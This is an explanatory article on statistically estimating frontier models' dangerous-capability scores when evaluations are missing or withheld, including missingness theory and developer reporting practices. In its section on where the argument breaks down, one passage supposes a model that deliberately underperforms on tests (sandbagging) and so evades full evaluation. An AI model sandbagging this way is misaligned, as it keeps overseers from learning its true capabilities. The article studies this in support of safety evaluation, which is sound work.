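# Estimating a frontier model's dangerous capability when some evaluations are missing because of their results

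## What is being estimated, and from what data

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model could do severe harm or help someone else do it, for example by writing working cyberattacks or guiding laboratory work on a lethal virus. Developers and outside evaluators run many of these tests on frontier models, the most capable models of their day, but they seldom run every test on every model, and they do not publish everything they run.

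In a typical case, a company releases a new model with its scores on coding, graduate-level science questions and a multiple-choice computer security test. It gives no score for writing exploits, which are programs that use software flaws to break into systems. A regulator wants to know how high that score probably is. The missing score is the target score, and the published scores from which an analyst has to predict it are the input scores.

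AI companies already reason this way, usually without the statistics. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes a "relative capability assessment", in which a developer compares a new model with an older one it has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on tests that track general ability, the developer infers that it is no more dangerous, without testing every high-risk skill. Similarly, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic placed the model below its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons partly because it shared several weaknesses with a sibling, Claude Mythos 5.1. The Forum also warns that two models can match on general tests while one of them has improved in the narrow area that matters.

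### Evaluations and batteries

Dangerous-capability evaluations test what a model enables a particular actor to accomplish, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, whereas alignment evaluations test whether the model behaves as its developers intend. A perfectly obedient model can be dangerous if its user is malicious.

Most of the testing falls into a few areas. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the document that the company published alongside its November models, has separate sets of evaluations for biological and chemical capabilities, for cybersecurity and for AI self-improvement. Some examples give the flavour:

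- Cyber: ExploitBench gives a model a software vulnerability and measures whether it can develop a complete exploit. British and American government testers used it in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.
- Biology: the Virology Capabilities Test poses hard questions drawn from research and laboratory work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), against an expert baseline of 21.6%.
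- Autonomy: *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) splits self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself elsewhere, into a chain of sub-tasks and combines the success rates.

An evaluation battery is the full set of tests that someone could run on a model to judge one or more capabilities. The tests overlap but are not interchangeable. The cyber part of *A Behavioural Framework* ranges from multiple-choice knowledge questions through hacking puzzles to working exploits, because a model may understand a vulnerability and still be unable to use it. Scores on related tests can also move in different directions. In SecureBio's results, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on the virology test and modestly higher on a test about human pathogens, but lower on one about molecular biology.

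The target must also specify the model's configuration, because safeguards can change the score. In SecureBio's test of evading the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders, a special variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored 69.8%, while every variant with the public product's safeguards refused every request. Here the target is capability with safeguards off, unless a passage specifies otherwise.

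### Why few models get the whole battery

Cost is the most obvious reason some evaluations are missing. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) reports that evaluations can cost up to thousands of dollars and take up to several days. Automated question sets are among the cheapest. The Frontier Model Forum notes that expert red teaming and human uplift studies need human participation and take longer, but they also give stronger evidence. In expert red teaming, specialists try to draw dangerous help out of a model. Human uplift studies measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it.

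Evaluators also have little time. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, got updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. An evaluator without that early access and the variant that lacked safeguards would have seen only refusals on the DNA-screening test.

Secrecy also limits the data. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) sorts its biology tests into public tests, private tests of dual-use skills, and private tests that map directly onto harmful agents. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of an internal test built on 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. Outsiders without those results cannot run that test on another company's model. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed common framework for such testing, lists the consequences: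 existing tests are tied to one vendor, cover a single capability, or yield separate measurements that nobody can combine into one profile.

Gaps appear even when one organisation does all the testing. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record mostly of safeguards and behaviour, covered 17 benchmarks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on the same day, but the tracker held 16 results for Astra and nine for Sol. It held eight for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan says it publishes every result, so a short list need not mean that anyone withheld results.

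Results for many models on many evaluations form a score table, with one row per model and one column per evaluation. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a large one from public sources. Their raw collection covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 4,493 of its 59,408 cells (7.6%) held a score. After they dropped the sparsest rows and columns, 84 models and 133 benchmarks remained, and the table was still only 23.3% full. The filled cells are concentrated among popular models and popular benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding, tool use and general knowledge. Scores can also shift by one to three points when a test is repeated, and by more than five when the software that administers it changes.

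### Notation, with a small example

The notation follows Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet (2024), in *Adaptive Optimization for Prediction with Missing Data*. For each model, X = (X₁, …, X_d) is the list of d input scores and Y is the target score. M = (M₁, …, M_d) is the missingness pattern: M_j = 1 when input score j is missing and M_j = 0 when it is present. M_Y does the same job for the target. (Some authors use 1 for "observed" instead, so it pays to check.)

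The numbers in this table are invented.

| Model | X₁ coding | X₂ science | X₃ security knowledge | Y exploit writing | M | M_Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 61 | 55 | 12 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B | 57 | – | 63 | 21 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| C | 66 | 74 | – | 34 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| D | 71 | 78 | 76 | – | (0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| E | 79 | – | – | 52 | (0, 1, 1) | 0 |
| New | 75 | 80 | – | ? | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

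A crude estimate for the new model uses coding alone. Its coding score of 75 lies between model C's 66 and model E's 79, and linear interpolation between their exploit scores gives about 46. This ignores the science score and any information from security knowledge. But using only complete rows would leave just model A, which is not enough data for a fit. The analyst therefore needs methods that can use incomplete rows, and those methods depend on why the cells are empty.

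### Three kinds of missingness

The classification goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin, who asked in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) when an analyst may ignore the process that made data go missing. He found that an analyst using likelihood or Bayesian methods may ignore it when the data are missing at random and the parameters that govern the gaps are distinct from those that govern the data. Three cases now have standard names.

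Scores are **missing completely at random** if the probability of any pattern of gaps does not depend on the scores, seen or unseen, so that P(M, M_Y | X, Y) = P(M, M_Y). This would hold if a storage failure deleted four models' exploit-writing runs and would have done so whatever the models had scored.

Scores are **missing at random** if the probability that a score is missing depends only on scores the analyst can see. The name misleads many people because the gaps can be highly systematic. For example, if a developer runs an expensive exploit test only on models with a published security-knowledge score above 70, the absent exploit scores are missing at random, because the published score alone determines which models are tested.

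Scores are **not missing at random** if the probability that a score is missing depends on the score itself, or on something unobserved that is related to it. This happens when a developer runs the exploit test and leaves the result out of the system card because it is high. The same would generally be true, even without concealment, if the company in the earlier example had used an unpublished internal score as its trigger.

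Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, point out that Rubin's 1976 paper did not mention data "missing completely at random" but wrote of data "observed at random". They also found authors using "missing at random" in two senses, one about only the pattern of missing data that occurred and a stronger one about every pattern that could have occurred. The stronger sense is the natural one for evaluations, where the issue is a rule for choosing or publishing tests.

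The score table can only partly show which case holds. If models without an exploit score have visibly higher coding scores than the rest, the gaps are not completely random. But the table can't show whether the scores are missing "at random" or "not at random". Suppose ten models have nearly identical coding, science and security scores. Five report exploit results that average 30, and five report none. The missing results might also average 30, or they might average 60 and their developers might have withheld them for that reason. The published table would be the same either way.

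Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*. Any model in which the gaps depend on unseen values has a counterpart in which the values are missing at random. The two fit the observed data exactly as well but predict different values for the empty cells. More data of the same kind, or a better test, will not help unless the analyst is willing to accept some assumption without testing it. Evidence from outside the table about why the cells are empty does help. When there is no such evidence, *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a textbook treatment, recommends what-if analyses, which show how far the answer moves under different assumptions.

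### Missing inputs and a missing target

A missing value in an input column causes a different problem from a missing value in the target column, and the two are easy to confuse.

In the table above, model C is missing an input, its security-knowledge score. The analyst can still learn about exploit writing from model C because its exploit score is present, but needs a way to use the incomplete row. The new model lacks the same input, so the problem recurs at prediction. One statistical approach fills in the missing inputs and then fits a regression, and another lets the regression vary with which inputs are missing.

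Model D was meant to inform the regression, but its exploit score, Y, is missing, so it provides no direct evidence of how exploit scores relate to the inputs. The new model's exploit score is also missing, but that is the quantity being estimated. If exploit scores are missing for reasons that the input scores fully capture, the remaining rows can still give the right relation, provided the regression uses those inputs and has the right form. If scores are missing because they are high, the remaining rows come from models with lower exploit scores, and the regression gives estimates that are too low. For example, if model D's developer had measured a score of 64 and withheld it, including that score would put the new model on a straight line between D and E and give an estimate of 58 instead of 46.

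The distinction limits how much the literature can help here. Bertsimas and colleagues designed their adaptive regressions to handle missing inputs whatever the reason for the gaps, which would include selective publication of test results. But their set-up assumes a known Y for every row used in fitting, so it does not correct for the most dangerous models being missing from those rows.

### Which results are unfavourable

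An unfavourable result is one the developer would rather not show. That means a low score on a commercial benchmark but usually a high score on a dangerous-capability test, since a high score there can oblige the developer to add safeguards or delay a release. It can also prevent the public release of a model's weights, the files needed to run it. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes a framework under which the Chinese developer would restrict the release of weights in some circumstances.

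Both directions can appear in one announcement. Moonshot's October 2026 post launching Kimi K3.1 Pro mostly listed benchmark gains (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), but one section explained how the company had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from training but kept general coding skills. This also complicates prediction, because a coding score will overstate the exploit score of a model trained this way.

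A developer that skips a dangerous-capability test its model would pass hides capability, whereas one that skips a commercial benchmark its model would fail hides weakness. These omissions push an estimate of dangerous capability in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel. Withheld high exploit scores bias the fitted relation, and so the estimate, downward. If a low coding score is withheld, an analyst who fills the gap with what similar models reported will put in too large a number. That tends to make the estimate too high, because benchmark scores mostly rise together. In the table that Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled, 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with a single measure of general capability.

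### How to measure the error

Three measures are often used to judge these estimates. Held-out error is the error on known scores that the analyst hid from the method while fitting it. Median absolute error is the median of |Ŷ − Y|, in score points, where Ŷ is the predicted score and Y is the true score. R-squared is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations of the true scores from their mean. It is 1 when the predictions are perfect, 0 when they are no better than always guessing the mean, and negative when they are worse than that.

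Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores at random, predicted them from the rest of the table and reported a median absolute error of 4.6 points. They chose the median because a few very large errors would have dominated an average. That is sensible for a practitioner deciding which benchmarks to skip, but the median does not show how large the errors above it are, and the few largest may matter most to someone worried about a dangerous model. Any measure of held-out error also covers only scores that somebody chose to publish, because analysts cannot check their predictions of unpublished ones.

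## Find out why each evaluation is missing

The score table doesn't show why a cell is empty, so an analyst has to look for the reason in release dates, system cards, safety frameworks and evaluators' reports. Finding the reason often matters more than the choice of regression. A missing exploit-writing score has little effect on the estimate if the test came out a year after the model, but it can make the estimate badly wrong if the developer ran the test and withheld the score because it disliked the result.

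### A procedure for sorting the empty cells

Most gaps have one of six causes. The test may not have existed yet, it may have cost too much, or the developer may run it only after certain results on a cheaper screening test, which the model did not produce. The developer may also have used a related model's result as a proxy, skipped the test because it expected a bad result, or run the test without publishing the result. The checks below start with the causes that tend to leave written records.

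1. Compare the date of the test with the date of the model. If the test came out later and nobody went back to the older model, the test did not exist yet.
2. Search for the result outside the launch documents. An outside evaluator may have published it, and developers often print an older model's scores for comparison when they release the next one. Those numbers need some care. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for example, the comparison values for the older model o3 come from its latest version and may differ slightly from the values at launch.
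3. Read what the developer says about the scope of its testing. If it mentions running the test but gives no number, the result is unpublished.
4. Find out whether a screening test controls access to the full test, and whether this model's screening score fell short.
5. Check whether the model is a variant of one that the developer did test. If so, the developer may have let the relative's result stand for both.
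6. Look at comparable models. If a developer ran no human uplift study on any of its models that year, strong or weak, cost is a good explanation.

If these checks don't explain an empty cell, the developer may have skipped the test because it expected a bad result, or run the test and withheld the result. Outsiders usually can't tell which. Many developers also document their work badly. The cautious default is to treat the cell as not missing at random. Where two causes fit equally well, the analyst should record both and assume the more damaging one.

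The next table shows the kind of missingness each cause produces. Its last column gives the likely error in the estimate for an untested model if the analyst fits a regression to the tested models and ignores the gaps.

| Why the target score is missing | Kind of missingness | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| The test did not exist yet | At random, if the regression includes the release date | Small for new models |
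| It cost too much | Completely at random if the budget had nothing to do with scores; at random if it followed published scores | Small |
| A screening result did not trigger it | At random if the screening score is published and in the regression; otherwise usually not at random | Too high |
| A related model's result served as a proxy | At random if the developer relied on published facts; otherwise usually not at random | Too low, if the analyst copies the score of a weaker relative |
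| The developer expected a bad result and skipped it | Not at random, unless the expectation rested only on published scores | Too low |
| The developer ran it and did not publish | Not at random, if the result affected the decision | Too low |

For the screening row, the error arises only when the screening score is unpublished or left out of the regression. If a developer runs the full test only on models with alarming private screening results, the analyst has only those models to learn from, so estimates for the untested models come out too high. If the developer instead avoids the full test whenever an alarming result is likely, the estimates come out too low, as they do when high scores are withheld. A regulator may prefer estimates that err on the high side, but needs to know which error to expect.

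Scores in the same column can be missing for different reasons. Older models may lack an exploit score because the test is new, while a recent model may lack one because the developer withheld the result. The analyst can treat the older models' missing scores as harmless and still worry about the recent one. Counts of what developers report can show how common missing scores are, but not why a particular score is missing.

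### When the testing rule drops out

Testing can depend on results without biasing an estimate, and a few lines of algebra show why.

Suppose first that every model has all its input scores X, and only the target score Y has gaps. Let θ stand for the parameters that relate Y to X, such as the slope and intercept of a regression line. Let φ stand for the parameters of the testing rule, such as a cut-off. The likelihood is the probability of everything the analyst sees, including which cells are empty, treated as a function of θ and φ. A tested model i contributes

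p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ) × P(M_Y = 0 | xᵢ, yᵢ; φ),

which is the probability of its target score times the probability that a model with those scores gets tested and reported. For an untested model nobody knows y, so the analyst has to add up over every value it could have had:

∫ p(y | xᵢ; θ) × P(M_Y = 1 | xᵢ, y; φ) dy.

The second expression is the difficult one because its integral contains both the testing rule and the unseen score, and separating them requires knowing the rule.

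Now suppose that the decision to test depends only on the published input scores. Then P(M_Y = 1 | xᵢ, y; φ) has no y in it and can be written g(xᵢ; φ). It moves outside the integral. What remains inside is the total probability of all possible target scores, which is 1. The likelihood for the whole table becomes

L(θ, φ) = ∏ₜₑₛₜₑd p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ) × ∏ₜₑₛₜₑd [1 − g(xᵢ; φ)] × ∏ᵤₙₜₑₛₜₑd g(xᵢ; φ).

Only the first product contains θ, so an analyst can estimate θ by maximising that product alone, which means fitting the regression to the tested models and ignoring the testing rule. This works however strongly developers' choice of tests depends on results, provided those results are published and the regression uses them.

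Rubin's second condition was that θ and φ be distinct, so that any testing rule could occur with any relation between the scores. This condition would fail if developers had set their cut-off using private knowledge of how screening scores translate into exploit scores, because the cut-off would then be evidence about θ. Ignoring the testing rule in that case generally loses some information but doesn't bias the estimate.

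The argument also works when input scores are missing. Eggen and Verhelst (1992), in *Item Calibration in Incomplete Testing Designs*, set out the general version for school tests. Write u_obs for all the scores on file, u_mis for all the missing ones and m for the whole pattern of gaps. If the pattern depends only on u_obs, then

∫ f(u_obs, u_mis; θ) h(m | u_obs; φ) du_mis = h(m | u_obs; φ) ∫ f(u_obs, u_mis; θ) du_mis,

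and again the testing rule h separates from everything that involves θ. The price is that the analyst needs one joint model for all the scores, including every score that influenced a decision to test. Simple averages get no such protection.

### A worked example

In an invented example, five models score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 on a screening test. Each would score 10 points lower on the full test, but the developer runs the full test only on models that score 60 or more on the screening test.

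| Model | Screening score | True full score | Published full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 30 | – |
| Q | 50 | 40 | – |
| R | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| S | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| T | 80 | 70 | 70 |

The published full scores average 60, while the true average over all five models is 50. An analyst who has the screening scores can fit a line through R, S and T. The line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −10, and it predicts full scores of 30 for P and 40 for Q. Averaging these two predictions with the three published scores gives the true average of 50.

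Without the screening column, the analyst has full scores of 50, 60 and 70 and two blanks. The blanks might be 30 and 40, or they might equally be 85 and 90 if the developer had tested all five models and hidden the worst results. No method can recover the true average from the three scores alone, because they are consistent with both possibilities.

In the example, full scores follow exactly from screening scores, but real scores scatter around the line. As long as screening alone decides which models get tested, this scatter makes the line less certain without biasing it. The scatter does bias the line when developers withhold high full scores, because the published results then come from the weaker models at each screening score.

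### The precedent from adaptive testing

Examiners faced this problem decades ago in computerised adaptive testing, where a program chooses each question based on the candidate's answers so far. Strong candidates get harder questions. Every candidate leaves most of the question bank unanswered, and which answers are missing depends on how the candidate did on earlier questions.

Mislevy and Wu (1996), in *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, sorted missing answers by cause, as an analyst must sort missing evaluations. The causes included adaptive selection, time limits, omitted responses and candidates' own choice of tasks, and for each one they asked whether the analyst may ignore it. The analyst may ignore adaptive selection if the test measures a single ability. A developer that picks its own tests is most like a candidate who chooses which questions to answer. Ignoring that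 choice is harder to justify, because the candidate probably has some idea of how each question would go.

Eggen and Verhelst worked through a simpler design called multistage testing. All students first take a test of medium difficulty. Those who score above a cut-off then take a harder test, and those below it take an easier one. The probability that a student gets a particular set of questions is therefore 1 if the earlier scores meet the criterion and 0 if they don't. The earlier scores are all recorded, so the rule drops out as in the derivation above.

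Eggen and Verhelst then considered tests that examiners assign using outside information. In the Dutch national assessment, a teacher's judgement decided which of two tests a student took. That judgement is related to the student's ability but is not part of the test answers. Estimates are correct when the analysis includes the judgement, but leaving it out makes it missing data too, and the missing answers are then no longer missing at random. Eggen and Verhelst thought this mistake was common, partly because standard software of the time, such as BILOG, had no place to enter the judgement.

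How much this biases the results depends on what the analyst has to estimate. *Violations of ignorability in computerized adaptive testing* (Glas, 2006) examined adaptive tests that used outside information about candidates or let them go back and change answers. When the difficulty of the questions was already known, the estimates of ability showed no gross increase in bias. When the difficulties had to be estimated from the same data, the estimates were biased. Someone estimating a dangerous-capability score is usually in the second situation, because the relation between the exploit test and the other tests has to be estimated from the same selectively tested models.

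Adaptive testing is also easier to handle because a program chooses the questions by a fixed rule, and the data file contains every answer the program used to choose them. AI developers seldom provide such a clear rule and complete record.

### Where the argument breaks down

An analyst who can't see a developer's private screening results is in the same position as one who lacks the teacher's judgement. Suppose several models have the same published security-knowledge score of 60, and their exploit scores would range from 30 to 70 and average 50 if all were tested. If their developers give the exploit test only to models that do well on a private screen, the published exploit scores might average 60. Regressing on the security-knowledge score won't correct this overestimate, because every model has the same score. Publishing the private screening scores could correct it, even if the developers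 ran no more exploit tests.

A full result may also be missing because the developer decided whether to run the test based on a checkpoint, a version of the model saved partway through training. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers are exploring whether they can test a checkpoint and then use automated metrics to confirm that later training did not change the model too much, though these techniques are not yet reliable. Suppose a checkpoint scores 58 on a screen with a cut-off of 60, so the developer skips the full test. After more training, the released model scores 66, and the developer publishes that score. The developer followed its rule, but the analyst sees only the 66, so the missing full result looks like concealment.

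A hard cut-off causes a different problem: the data can meet the definition of missing at random even though the analyst has no full-test scores for models below it. In the worked example, the developer never ran the full test on a model that screened below 60, so the estimates for P and Q came from extending the regression line beyond the data. They were right only because the relation between screening and full-test scores was linear. If writing exploits took a minimum level of skill that P and Q lacked, both would score 0 on the full test. The true average over the five models would then be 36, but the regression would still give 50.

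The opposite error is more worrying. A model might score 50 on the screening test but be capable of 65 on the full test, because its training improved a narrow skill that the screening test does not cover, or because it deliberately underperforms on tests (sandbagging). With a hard cut-off, nobody would run the full test on it, so nobody would learn that such models exist. Running the full test on a few models below the cut-off would let the analyst check the line there.

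### How safety frameworks decide on further tests

Some companies have written down their triggers for further evaluation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of the three areas of dangerous capability it tracks. High capability significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability opens up a new kind of route. Every covered model first goes through "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests with pass marks ("indicative thresholds") that OpenAI sets beforehand. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model has not reached High or Critical capability and recommend nothing more. It can also ask for "deep dives", such as red teaming by experts, laboratory studies or assessments by outside evaluators.

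In a score table, this procedure would leave the automated columns fairly full and the deep-dive columns mostly empty, and the gaps would depend on the automated scores. The data would be missing at random if OpenAI published every automated score and the group followed the thresholds mechanically, but neither is assured. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise what it publishes, and the group uses "holistic judgment" and also sees notes on how to interpret the results. OpenAI does promise to disclose the scope of testing for major deployments, which helps with the third check in the sorting procedure.

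The framework also affects which models get their own rows. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, but includes incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one) only if they show unexpectedly large gains in capability. When a smaller OpenAI model has no dangerous-capability scores, a likely explanation is that OpenAI relied on the parent model's results.

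Strong early results can trigger further evaluations, as they did for OpenAI's model Astra. In August 2026, before releasing the model, OpenAI announced that preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had run additional evaluations and concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI probably would not have run those additional evaluations if the early results had been weak.

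These rules change, so the relevant version is the one in force when the developer tested the model. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists insights from other deployed models among the sources for a risk assessment, which could allow OpenAI to use one model's results in place of another's.

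The Frontier Model Forum lists Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* among the documents in which developers set out when they will assess capabilities and what follows from the results. In its April 2025 account of common practice, the Forum, to which both companies belong, says that developers may begin with part of a benchmark and run the rest if the first scores come close to an area of concern. If comparison with an older model cannot establish that the new one is safe, they can then test for particular skills that a would-be attacker lacks, and after that simulate large parts of an attack. Many developers also decide in advance that a certain increase in performance, or a certain period of time, will prompt a fuller assessment, however far the model seems to be from a threshold.

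The time-based triggers help an analyst because they produce some full results that do not depend on a high screening score. But the Forum describes the field as a whole and does not say which company uses which trigger. To work out why a cell is empty for a Claude or Gemini model, the analyst still needs the developer's policy from the time of the test. The analyst should also check whether a published score covers the full benchmark or only its first part.

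### OpenAI's "Pro" systems

OpenAI sells a more expensive "Pro" version of some of its models, and the scores missing for these versions are a good test of the sorting procedure. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI described the Pro version as the same model, gpt-5-thinking, in a setting that uses "parallel test time compute". This means, roughly, that the system uses more computation on each question by trying several lines of reasoning at once. OpenAI judged its safety results for gpt-5-thinking to be "strong proxies" for the Pro version and did not rerun the evaluations.

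OpenAI made an exception for biology and ran its biological tests on the Pro version as well. Its reasons were that parallel computation can raise scores on some evaluations, and that gpt-5-thinking was already near the High threshold in that area. In effect, this is a screening rule: if the ordinary version scores near the threshold, the stronger one is tested too. The reasoning is sensible, but it implies that the ordinary version's scores can be too low to stand in for the stronger version's. The rule also fits a little awkwardly with the Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI aims to test with "the highest-capability tier of system settings".

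In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day, but published a system card only for Thinking. Two outside researchers objected that Pro was probably the best system in the world at several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, and that OpenAI had published no safety evaluations for it. They had discovered the issue by accident while testing another model, when they spent $6,000 running LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro did considerably better, and when they looked for official results to compare, they found that it had no system card either. They did not think GPT-5.4 Pro was likely to cause a catastrophe, largely because OpenAI's safeguards apply to it too, but they were concerned about the precedent and about outsiders losing track of how capable the best systems were.

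Someone replied that Pro was probably the ordinary model run in a system that generates several attempts and selects the best. If so, and if the ordinary model is safe to deploy even when malicious users build such systems themselves, then Pro should be safe too. OpenAI had used a similar argument for o3-pro in 2025, referring readers to the system card for o3. The critics corrected their post to say that Pro was probably not a separate model, that the practice went back at least to o3-pro, and that other people had complained about it before them. They still recommended that an independent team test such systems quickly after release. They noted that OpenAI had thought GPT-5's Pro version worth testing in biology, and that outsiders could not tell whether it had done the same for GPT-5.4.

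Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in biology and cybersecurity, so a somewhat higher score for Pro would not have changed the category unless it came close to Critical. But a few points matter to someone who wants the score itself. In the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI calls its capability results a lower bound, partly because other scaffolding (software built around a model to improve its results) could bring out more capability. Pro appears to be such scaffolding.

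GPT-5 Pro's missing results outside biology have a documented cause, which is that a related model's result was used as a proxy. The same cause is likely for GPT-5.4 Pro but not documented, and OpenAI may also have run tests that it did not publish. In both cases, it is better to adjust the ordinary version's score than to copy it into the empty cell. The analyst can estimate how much the Pro setting adds from evaluations on which both versions were tested, then add that gain to the ordinary version's score. For dangerous capabilities, the known tests of both versions are mostly in biology, so applying the same gain to exploit writing would be a guess.

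## Judge how selective the published record is

If the analyst can't tell why a cell is empty, they have to rely on how developers generally behave. A developer that publishes nearly everything it runs calls for a different default assumption from one that publishes only the results that suit it. Several studies have surveyed the public record, but most only count the missing results.

### The public score table

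Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled a table of benchmark scores that was 7.6% full before filtering and 23.3% full afterwards. Neither figure measures how much developers hold back. The first is low mainly because many benchmarks had scores for only a few models, and the second depends on the filter's thresholds. The filter kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. Raising those minimums to 20 and 12 would have shrunk the table to 41 models and 69 benchmarks and left it 47.8% full.

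The filter also removes some of the tests that matter most here. If a company runs a private exploit test on five of its own models and publishes the scores, the filter drops the test because it requires at least eight models. Most of the remaining columns are tests that many developers were willing to report.

The paper gives two accounts of where the scores come from, and they seem to conflict. In the description of data collection, roughly half the scores come from a source outside the model's own provider. In the summary of the filtered table, roughly four in five come from the provider's own materials and the rest from leaderboards and aggregators. These can't both be true of the same scores under the same definition.

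The most likely explanation is that developers publish each other's scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos began with launch posts, system cards and technical reports, which typically compare the new model with a few competitors. If four-fifths of the scores come from some developer's document but only half from the model's own developer, then about 30% come from competitors. It seems less likely that the first statement describes the raw collection of 4,493 scores and the second the 2,604 that survived the filter, because the filter would then have removed about 1,890 scores, of which only about 160 came from the models' own developers. The dataset gives a web address for every score, so an analyst who needs the exact split can count the scores from each type of source.

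If the first explanation is right, many of the "outside" scores are not independent. A company that publishes a competitor's results usually wants to make its own model look good, so it has a reason to choose benchmarks on which the competitor does badly. When several sources gave different scores for the same cell, Zeng and Papailiopoulos preferred the launch post, then the system card, and put leaderboards last. That keeps the table consistent, but a developer's number replaces an independent one wherever both exist. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that developers' own scores may be too favourable.

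### How often a second party reports

A developer's omission matters less if somebody else has tested the model. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that happens, using 101,955 results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks from leaderboards, common testing software and community contributions. The results cover 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, about 1.4% of all possible pairs. For 98.2% of the covered pairs, only one party had reported a score.

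That party is usually not the developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks (in which a model works through a long task using tools), 12.5% on general benchmarks, and 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

The last number is probably weak evidence about dangerous capabilities, even though it looks reassuring. Safety benchmarks also include tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, and outsiders can run many of these on any public model. A score on a private virology test that appears only in a system card would enter the collection only if someone added it. Tests of exploit writing are often more like the agentic benchmarks, whose scores most often come only from the developer.

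Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases where more than one organisation had reported the same metric. In 94 of them (52%), the scores differed by more than 5%. Developers may have published their best runs, but the organisations may also have used different settings, and some of the differences could be due to chance, which the 5% threshold doesn't account for. The documentation seldom shows which explanation is right. For the 180 pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries gave none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum output length, while the outsiders' entries gave 16.6% of them.

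### Epoch AI's test for strategic reporting

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to detect selection. They reasoned that if developers train their models for certain benchmarks, or publish only their good results, models should look stronger on the benchmarks developers report than on those they don't report. Most of the team worked at the research organisation Epoch AI. Google DeepMind, one of the developers in the test, funded the work.

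They put models and benchmarks on a single scale. Each model m has a capability C_m, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

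Ho and colleagues counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had published a score on it. Benchmarks that developers ignore tend to be newer and harder, so they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later. That left nine reported benchmarks, which they compared with the ten unreported ones that covered the most models. They estimated every model's capability once from each group. The scale has no natural zero, so the two estimates are comparable only if the groups share one benchmark, called the anchor. They repeated the comparison with different anchors and averaged the results.

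Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. Ho and colleagues call this a sixth of a year of progress, but at their own rate of 0.55 units a year it is more than a fifth, or about two and a half months. To test whether chance could explain the gap, they split the benchmarks at random 100 times for each anchor and computed the gap each time. The probability of a gap at least this large under random splitting (the p-value) ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22. They found no statistically significant evidence that developers were optimising for benchmarks or reporting strategically.

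That conclusion is right, but it doesn't show that developers report everything, because the test could have missed a substantial gap. For a rough calculation, suppose the random gaps follow a normal distribution and the p-value of 0.22 is two-sided. The observed gap is then 1.23 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is 0.12/1.23, or about 0.098. The 95% interval for the true gap runs from about −0.07 to 0.31, and its upper end is nearly seven months of progress. For the test to have an 80% chance of reaching significance, the true gap would have to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.27 units. Developers could therefore have inflated the apparent capability of their models by several months of progress, and the test would probably not have detected it. If the p-values are one-sided, the test is even weaker.

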